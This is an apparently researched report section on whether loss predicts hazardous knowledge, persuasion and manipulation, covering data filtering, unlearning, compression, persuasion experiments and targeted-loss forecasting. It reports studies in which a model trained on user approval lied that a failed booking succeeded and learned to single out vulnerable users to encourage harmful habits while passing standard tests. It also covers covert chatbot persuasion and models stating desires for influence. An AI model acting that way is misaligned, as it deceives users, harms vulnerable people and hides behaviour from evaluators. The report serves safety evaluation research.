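Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic and did measure perplexity. They used a classifier to find documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced them with other documents so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Perplexity on prose and code did not change significantly, nor did accuracy on MMLU.

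The result on code is especially relevant because OpenAI's published losses also come from code. Anthropic's two models would have looked the same on a measure like that. The evidence is limited, however, because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with and the researchers do not report what share of the text they removed. They also tried adding a second classifier, which had best recognised harmful documents in a synthetic test, but the two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it.

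The most direct evidence about loss comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical tokens rather than dropping whole documents, then measured loss separately on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields.

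The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with 7,000 times less compute. When developers scale data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so this corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 21 million parameters. The figure presumably depends on extrapolation, since Rathi and Radford trained nothing that small. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to using 30 times less compute. On multiple-choice tests, the token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, and no worse on other subjects.

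Subjects can also be separated within a single model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology change only a small, reserved set of parameters. After training, they set those parameters to zero. At any given loss on other subjects, this model had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed 6% more compute to reach the same general loss. To check whether a few extreme tokens were distorting the average, the researchers examined individual token losses, which were higher across biology text as a whole.

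### Hidden knowledge

Developers can also separate hazardous knowledge from general capability through unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced a method that changes the model's internal response to hazardous text but not to harmless text. It significantly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved scores on MMLU and a conversation test.

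But unlearning may only hide the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared how much biology text models had to be retrained on before their loss on biology returned to the level of an untreated model. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million tokens, while a model treated with RMU, another unlearning method from Li and colleagues, needed 13 million. Rathi and Radford found that RMU gave a much higher initial loss on medical text than filtering did, but the loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began.

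O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The model's score on hazardous biology rapidly recovered when they retrained it on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores.

A high loss on hazardous text is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, particularly if its developer has used unlearning. Retraining the model for a while and testing it again is much more informative. General loss would do little to distinguish a model that never learned the subject from one that could quickly recover it.

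### Compressed models that forget facts

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by deleting parameters (pruning) or by storing them less precisely. They often check the result by measuring perplexity. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found that perplexity barely changed until pruning had removed 45 to 60% of the parameters. Yet compressed versions of one model gave wrong or irrelevant answers to a factual question that the original answered correctly.

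*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) summarises the same research and reports significant declines on knowledge-heavy tasks after pruning only 25 to 30% of parameters. Pruning parameters in a fixed pattern removed more than 97% of accuracy on a factual quiz, while perplexity stayed reasonable.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) shows that how well perplexity predicts performance depends on the task. Perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked compressed models by how well they classified financial documents, but not by how well they answered questions about numbers. One pruned model kept much of its classification ability but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions.

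A compressed model may still hold some of the knowledge it seems to have lost. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested compressed models on questions they had answered correctly before compression, and found that they sometimes could no longer produce the answer but could still pick it from a list. Smaller Qwen models were more likely to lose the ability to pick the answer as well.

These results show that perplexity on general text can be very insensitive to whether a model knows individual facts. Two normally trained models with equal perplexity might not differ as much in what they know, because compression damages a model in ways that ordinary training doesn't. Compressed models would cause a loss-based alarm to give false alarms rather than misses, because they know less than their perplexity suggests.

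### Why ordinary models show such a close link

Ordinary models vary enormously in training compute, but probably much less in the share of their training text about any one subject, because developers draw on similar collections of web pages. As long as that is true, hazardous knowledge rises with general capability. If an experiment changes only the share of text about a hazardous subject, knowledge of that subject no longer tracks general capability.

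Suppose that a hazardous-knowledge score rises by 5 points for every tenfold increase in either compute or the subject's share of the training text. Suppose also that the two vary independently across a group of models, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten for compute and a factor of two for the subject's share. The correlation between compute and the score is then 0.96. If the standard deviation of the subject's share were also a factor of ten, the correlation would fall to 0.71. Among models with the same compute, all the differences in score would come from the subject's share.

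The strong correlation in Ren and colleagues' data therefore reflects how developers trained models up to 2024 and may not last. According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier laboratories now do at least basic filtering, and the more their filters differ, the less accurately general loss will predict hazardous knowledge.

Adding text on a hazardous subject is more worrying than filtering it out, because a loss-based alarm could then miss a dangerous model. The retraining experiments suggest that a small amount of text can be enough. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models caught up on biology after fewer than 100 million tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. The filtered models were small and had been trained only on Wikipedia, so a frontier model might need a different amount.

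Other subjects may be harder to filter out of training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, and doubts whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of how to defend them. It also raises the question of whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. If a model could, general capability would predict that knowledge better than the filtering experiments suggest.

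### How common a fact must be

A model's knowledge of a subject does not grow smoothly with the subject's share of the training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, each containing five facts such as a birth date and an employer. The models recalled almost none of these facts when the biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, and most of them above that share.

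A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25% of its training text. Its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and about 80% when they made up 40%. No hazardous subject would make up so much of a real training set, but recall depends on how often each fact appears, and at 25%, each of the 320,000 biographies accounted for less than one token in a million.

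Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long at a share of 20%, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but it still recalled almost nothing. Model size had a similar threshold. With the share held constant, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits of information. If a fact comes up in a share f of all predictions, storing one more bit about it lowers the average loss by f bits. The model could instead use that bit to predict the rest of the web better. If its loss on web text is C + A·M^−α, the gain from one more bit is αA·M^−(α+1). A model that minimises its loss will therefore learn the fact only if f is greater than

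f* = αA · M^−(α+1)

The quantization model gives a threshold of the same form. To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. They had predicted 1.283, based on an α of 0.283 for loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts 14 times rarer.

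The formula also explains why hazardous knowledge normally increases as general loss falls. The excess loss on web text is A·M^−α, so f* is proportional to that excess raised to the power (α+1)/α, which is about 4.5. Halving the excess loss would allow a model to learn facts 23 times rarer. General loss therefore indicates how rare a fact can be and still be worth learning, but whether a particular fact meets that threshold depends on how often it appears in the training text.

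Filtering may therefore only delay the learning of hazardous facts until models are larger. If a filter removes 98% of the text about a fact, making it 50 times rarer, the predicted and measured exponents imply that a model would need to be only 21 to 30 times as large to learn it anyway. These figures are rough because they come from invented biographies and small models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which suggests that the real delay could be longer.

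Sharp thresholds also reduce lead time because, as Gu and colleagues warn, small trial models may give little or no indication of what larger ones will learn from a small body of text. The jump in recall also appeared in their models' loss on the biographies, so it was not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring. Real subjects contain both common and rare facts, so a model's overall knowledge of a subject should rise more gradually, though it could still learn an important rare fact abruptly.

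It is hard to count how often a real fact appears in training data. Gu and colleagues cite Kandpal and colleagues (2023) on this problem and use Wikipedia page views as a substitute. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, as the theory predicts. The rate of improvement differed between families, so a threshold from one developer's models would not transfer reliably to another's.

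Even an accurate count of the text on a hazardous subject would not be enough to predict a model's knowledge of it, because two training sets with equal amounts of such text could produce models with very different knowledge. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the total amount of biographical text the same, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. In another experiment, they condensed real Wikipedia biographies into short lists of facts. Adding lists equal to 10% of the biographies' tokens quadrupled the number of facts the model learned.

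### Looking it up, and putting it to use

A model can use a fact it has not learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models on them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, but no defence held up when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text.

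Understanding a document is a general skill, and models with lower loss tend to be better at it. If a model has a search tool, its ability to answer hazardous questions may therefore follow general loss more closely than its recall of hazardous facts does, even if the developer has filtered the training text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for hazardous documents could also read them directly, which limits how much the model helps. This limit is weaker when the documents are too technical for the person to understand alone.

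Answering technical questions correctly falls well short of enabling harm. Jin and colleagues also measured how well each model resisted repeated attempts to extract hazardous content, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Knowledge, resistance and usability correlated with one another at only 0.33 to 0.56. Resistance depends on a model's propensity to refuse, so we shouldn't expect loss to predict it. Usability is closer to capability, but it varied by less than 9 points out of 100 across the models, even though their knowledge differed widely. The AI judge that graded the answers scored them about 18 points higher than human experts did, so its rankings are more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

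Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a real attempt would require. O'Brien and colleagues note that a real attempt may depend on interpreting images and using tools. Practical laboratory skill is even harder to test in writing. A high WMDP score is therefore a reason to test whether people can do more with the model than without it, but it doesn't prove that they can. A low score is better evidence of safety, but only for a model working from memory, because the same model might answer correctly if it could search for the papers.

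## Does skill at persuasion and targeted manipulation follow general loss?

A test of persuasion needs a listener rather than the answer key used to test hazardous knowledge, and the same words may convince one listener and annoy another. Larger models persuade better when researchers hold everything else constant. Among commercial models, though, post-training, instructions and the setting of the conversation can matter more than size, and none of these changes the base model's loss.

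### Persuasion, manipulation and targeting

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A fundraising chatbot is persuading when it explains what £10 will buy, but manipulating when it invents a deadline. The manipulation is targeted if the chatbot invents the deadline only for people who seem anxious. Most experiments measure only how much people's opinions or actions change, so their results can include the effects of both honest argument and deception.

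Loss measures how well a model predicts what somebody wrote, not how well it predicts what would persuade a reader. For example, a model's loss on a held-out fundraising letter is the same whether the letter raised £10,000 or nothing.

A base model may also be able to write very persuasive replies but rarely do so. Suppose 1 reply in 20 is unusually persuasive. If a second program picks the best of 12 replies, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 is unusually persuasive. The combined system is then far more persuasive, although the model's parameters and loss have not changed.

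There is still some reason to expect persuasive skill to improve as general loss falls. Novels, negotiations and forum arguments show how people respond to one another, and a model that predicts them better has probably learned more about what influences people. Lower loss should also come with more factual knowledge and more coherent writing, which help in an argument.

### How much does scale add?

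In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested single messages in a survey experiment with 25,982 participants. They used 24 models to generate 720 messages on 10 US political issues. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters to GPT-4, according to the survey paper *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024).

Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models' advantage seemed to come from completing the task, by staying coherent and on topic. Once a model can do that reliably, a lower loss may make a single message little more persuasive.

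A model can use more persuasive skill in a conversation than in a single message, because it can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

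The experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, developers' own post-training | 0.32 (compatible with zero) |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
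| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The result for models with identical post-training is the best evidence that persuasion follows general loss. Each tenfold increase in compute raises persuasion by a fixed amount and shrinks the excess loss by a fixed factor, so persuasion can have a steady relation to loss despite diminishing returns to scale. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute, which would add about 3.1 points of persuasion at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. This conversion is rough because the persuasion experiments did not measure loss and the models came from several families.

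The relation becomes much weaker when developers use their own post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. On their overall trend, a gain that large would take about 160 times the compute.

The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5, by 11.8 points to 10.5, even though GPT-4.5 has the lower published loss. This comparison assumes that the newer GPT-4o kept the original base model. The two came out within about a month of each other. Grok-3, which probably used more compute than either, scored only 9.1 points. These comparisons involve few models, but the release dates are too close for general progress over time to explain the results.

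### Small models and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the main model wrote at least 12 replies, and this "reward model" chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. It then matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

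A loss-based alarm could easily miss a system in which a small model writes replies and a reward model chooses between them. The small model has a comparatively high loss, and adding the reward model does not lower it. Training the same open models to copy 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no significant effect, so the gains in persuasiveness came from choosing between replies rather than imitating successful ones.

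The researchers also gave models personal information about participants. In the simplest version, this was the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. Other versions used details such as age, gender and party in training. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

This is good evidence that a few personal facts don't make a political argument irresistible. It is much weaker evidence about targeted manipulation, because an argument about public policy is very different from a long relationship in which a chatbot exploits someone's loneliness or dependence.

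Facts and evidence increased persuasion more than personal data did. When instructed to provide information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lower-loss models probably contain more facts, but instructions and post-training determine how many a model includes in a conversation. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate.

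### Better than experts, under some conditions

In May 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues) found no evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods. Less than a year later, in March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le) reported that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

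For most of those ten months, OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling slowly. The change in results between the two studies suggests that OpenAI's loss curve would have given little advance warning. The change does not measure how much models improved, because the studies made different comparisons.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison of AI with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than random members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

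Coaching the debaters with help from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Limiting message length therefore changed persuasion more than a tenfold increase in compute did in the 2025 experiments.

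Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A high score in such an experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model persuaded people by argument or deception.

The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions, letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, so a threshold found for one might not apply to the other.

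The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Hidden intentions and real life

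How much a model persuades people also depends on what they think it is doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

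Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the policy, so some participants may have seen very little of its argument. Anyone trying to influence people through an ordinary assistant would face the same limit. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations.

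Covert influence can work better on smaller decisions. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose the sponsored product 40.7% of the time when the chatbot hid its intention to persuade. This was 20.5 points lower than when the chatbot didn't have to hide its intention, but twice the rate when the products were merely placed in view. Participants noticed the influence much less often than it succeeded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested persuasion on 60 UK policy positions and found that telling people in advance that a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less effective.

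A disclosure on the screen can thus reduce a model's influence while its loss and skill stay the same. Success in experiments is also a poor guide to influence in the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that models beat experts in studies but finds no evidence of a matching effect outside studies. This may be because people rarely give a stranger's chatbot ten minutes of attention, or because nobody is measuring the effect well. In either case, a loss threshold based on laboratory persuasion would warn of an ability, but the harm would depend on many other factors.

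### Training on approval and a vulnerable minority

Political experiments mostly test arguments that would work on many people. Targeted manipulation may work on very few people and not be used on the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model can learn such targeting without anyone asking it to.

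The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

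The targeted behaviour appeared in conversations that resembled therapy. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The minority's backgrounds contained clues, such as a description of the user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the backgrounds did not describe these users as gullible.

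The invented figures below show how an average hides such behaviour. Model A targets the vulnerable minority, and model B makes occasional mistakes with everyone.

| Users | Share of users | Harmful replies, model A | Harmful replies, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2% | 80% | 1.7% |
| Others | 98% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Model A's average rate of harmful replies is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 1.7%. The two models have the same average, although a vulnerable user is 47 times as likely to get a harmful reply from model A as from model B. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users. If the test questions contain no personal background, model A may give a harmful reply only once in 1,000 attempts and look much safer than model B.

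The developer's own figures could even improve. Suppose the vulnerable users' approval rises from 40% to 90%, while everyone else's stays the same. Average approval then rises by one percentage point, which a developer would probably take for a small improvement in the product.

Williams and colleagues saw this problem when they gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than before. The therapy model trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour.

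Measuring loss again after this training would hardly reveal the change either. If conversations with vulnerable users made up 2% of the chat text in a held-out set, and chat text made up 1% of the whole set, a change of 2 nats per token in those conversations would move the average loss by only 0.0004 nats. Small training runs can differ by that much by chance.

Sorting the results by type of user makes the problem obvious. In the invented example, model A would have a 99% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in three conversations with vulnerable users. But the tester has to know which trait to vary, and a model may respond to clues nobody thought to test. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

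The experiment was limited to simulated users and mostly used an 8-billion-parameter model, although harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results are stronger evidence about propensity than about capability, because training taught the model to exploit certain users but nobody measured whether it could manipulate real people. Propensity may have little to do with general ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found the two largely unconnected when it tested whether models would choose harmful tools, but it did not test persuasion.

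### What base models state about influence

Pretraining might also make a model more inclined to seek influence. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 255 models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. They trained 85 on each of three datasets: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and a mixture of web pages and machine-written text.

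A relative scaling law describes whether the gap between two subjects grows or shrinks as compute increases. If the error on each subject follows E = αF^−β, where F is compute, the ratio between them is

G = E_subject / E_baseline = γF^Δβ

Here γ is the ratio of the two α values, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the subject's. If Δβ is negative, the subject improves faster than the baseline and the ratio of their losses falls. In the models trained on the mixed dataset, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss on science and engineering questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and engineering loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, close to parity, which gives a Δβ of about −0.05.

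Models became better at predicting Nigerian and Sri Lankan English, but they improved faster on US English, so those gaps widened too. A falling average loss can therefore hide growing differences between groups of people as well as between subjects.

To study risk, Held and colleagues used statements that Anthropic researchers had written with the help of language models. They sorted the statements into five clusters and measured the probability each model gave to answers expressing the risky view. With more compute, models gave higher probability to answers favouring self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but not to those favouring scheming or resisting human control. For each tenfold increase in compute, the probability changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points for scheming, and by between −0.39 and −0.03 percentage points for resisting control.

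These results show that risk-related answers do not all change together as loss falls. However, the influence cluster measures stated desires, such as wanting a large following, wealth or power. A model can assign a high probability to "I want to influence the world" without being able to influence anyone. The largest models also used about 380,000 times less compute than the estimate for GPT-4o, and none had been post-trained.

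The statements closest to manipulation, including one about deceiving a user for that user's own good, are in the scheming cluster, which barely changed. But in the 2025 conversation experiments, larger models with the same post-training were more persuasive. A model may therefore become better at changing people's minds without becoming more likely to endorse deceiving them, and an operator who wants to use it to manipulate people needs only its skill at persuasion.

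## Does loss measured on chosen text work better than the overall average?

A targeted loss counts only text chosen to represent the capability, which is the simplest way to stop the average from hiding improvement on a rare subject. In the earlier example, the targeted loss would have fallen by 2 nats instead of 0.00002. But it is still an average over tokens and has some of the same weaknesses.

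### From a pile of text to an alarm

Whether loss on chosen text works better than the overall average depends on which text is chosen. Papers and manuals are obvious candidates for technical knowledge. For cyberattack, a tester might use security researchers' reports on how they found a flaw. Suitable text is harder to find for manipulation, because a collection of fraudulent letters usually doesn't record which ones worked.

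The chosen text must stay out of the training data. A model that has memorised a passage could have a perplexity close to 1 on it, the lowest possible value (*Language Models*, 2023). *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used only text from the months just before its tests. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) instead removed every training document that shared a paragraph with its test set. This check would miss paraphrases. *Paloma* also didn't apply it to code, where lines are short and often repeated, which is a serious gap if the danger is cyberattack.

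Testers can also check afterwards whether test questions leaked into the training data. In each question, Huang and colleagues took the 20% of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even these tokens had unusually high probabilities, the question had probably been in the model's training data. Because of this check, they left three Qwen models out of their analysis of mathematics.

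Models also have to be tested under the same conditions. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes much of the effect of different tokenizers, although Magnusson and colleagues prefer models that share a vocabulary. Text is easier to predict when more of the preceding text is available, so Huang and colleagues gave every model 1,900 tokens of context. They also found that the link between loss and test scores grew stronger as they increased the amount of text used to measure loss, up to about 3 million characters (roughly six novels), and then levelled off.

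A control text shows whether an improvement is specific to the subject. Suppose a new model's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.62 bits per byte on the hazardous subject, and from 0.70 to 0.63 on ordinary science writing. General improvement probably accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.18 fall, and something else, such as extra training text on the subject, must explain the other 0.11. The alarm should still depend on the full 0.18, because hazardous knowledge is just as dangerous when it comes from general improvement.

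To set the alarm level, testers need models whose loss and ability they already know. Suppose scores on a harmless proxy test rise by 8 points for each 0.1 bits per byte that loss falls, with a typical error of 3 points, and the fitted line reaches a worrying score of 60 at a loss of 0.50. An alarm set at 0.50 would miss about half of the models that score exactly 60. An alarm set at 0.575, where the predicted score is 54 (two typical errors below 60), would miss only about 2% of them, but it would also go off for half of the models that score 54.

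### Does narrower text predict better?

Huang and colleagues compared 31 openly available base models on 12 tests. They measured loss on text matched to each ability, using recent web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between loss and the average test score was about −0.95. The models came from many organisations and differed in training data, tokenizer and design, all of which make it hard to apply one developer's loss threshold to another's models.

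The correlation was considerably weaker when the text didn't match the skill being tested, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. Even a slight mismatch had some effect. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. When some of the models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone. Text for predicting cyberattack ability would probably need to be a mixture too.

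This is good evidence for targeted loss, although the models ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, and models that differ so much in size are easy to tell apart. Huang and colleagues also left out models too weak to do the tests, so their results don't show that targeted loss can warn of an ability before it appears. One family, DeepSeek-Coder, consistently scored higher on programming than its loss predicted. The researchers suspect its training included private data resembling the tests. A developer who trained a model specially for a dangerous task might produce the same kind of exception, which a warning based on loss would miss.

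Magnusson and colleagues measured loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, including individual Reddit forums, programming languages and academic fields. One of their models, trained only on the cleaned web pages of C4, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 200,000. The second collection was full of LaTeX, the code used to typeset scientific formulas, and C4's filters had perhaps removed nearly all such code. It would have been wrong to conclude from the high perplexity that the model knew no science.

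In a preliminary check, they also found that lower loss on some kinds of text went with higher scores on certain tests and lower scores on others. Choosing text by intuition is therefore risky, and testers might do better to use data. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) looks for text on which models' losses track their scores on a given test, then trains new models on it. In its larger experiment, the chosen text gave better results than a random sample on 7 of 8 tests, even though the chosen text came from a pool of 3.2 billion different tokens and the random sample from 8.2 billion. For tests in German, Spanish, French and Italian, the method selected more text than usual in the test's language.

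Testers could use the same method to choose test text for a dangerous capability if they had a safe proxy test and enough models to compare. The method would find text on which loss correlates with the capability across existing models, but predicting that text may not require the capability.

### Task ladders

Measuring targeted loss on a finished model gives little lead time. A task ladder is a method for forecasting that loss, and then the test score, from much smaller models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large ones.

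The forecast has two steps. The researchers first predict the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers to one test, with a scaling law of the same form as the one for general loss. They then convert this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a is how far the score can rise above b, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest. The value of k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

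Across eight multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the tests, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 points for both models. When the researchers predicted accuracy from the model's size and training data, without using loss as an intermediate step, the average error was more than 30 points.

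These forecasts are impressive, but they are least certain on the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where a warning matters most. Suppose a is 0.75 and k is −10. Near L₀, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost 4 points, while on the flat parts of the curve it changes almost nothing. L₀ also can't be located from the small models' results if all of them are still guessing. Bhagia and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the probabilities of the answers without listing them as options, because models need several billion parameters to handle a list of options.

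Bhagia and colleagues also tried general loss on C4 in place of task loss. This cut the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 16.9% of the actual score to 1.4%, but raised the error for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. General loss tended to do better on tests whose results fluctuated from one saved copy of a model to the next, so part of its advantage may be luck. They still recommend task loss as a rule, because general loss may not suit tests in unfamiliar fields.

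The error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter target tended to be larger when the task loss varied more over the last ten saved copies of a small model, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can therefore use this variation to tell which forecasts to distrust before training the large model.

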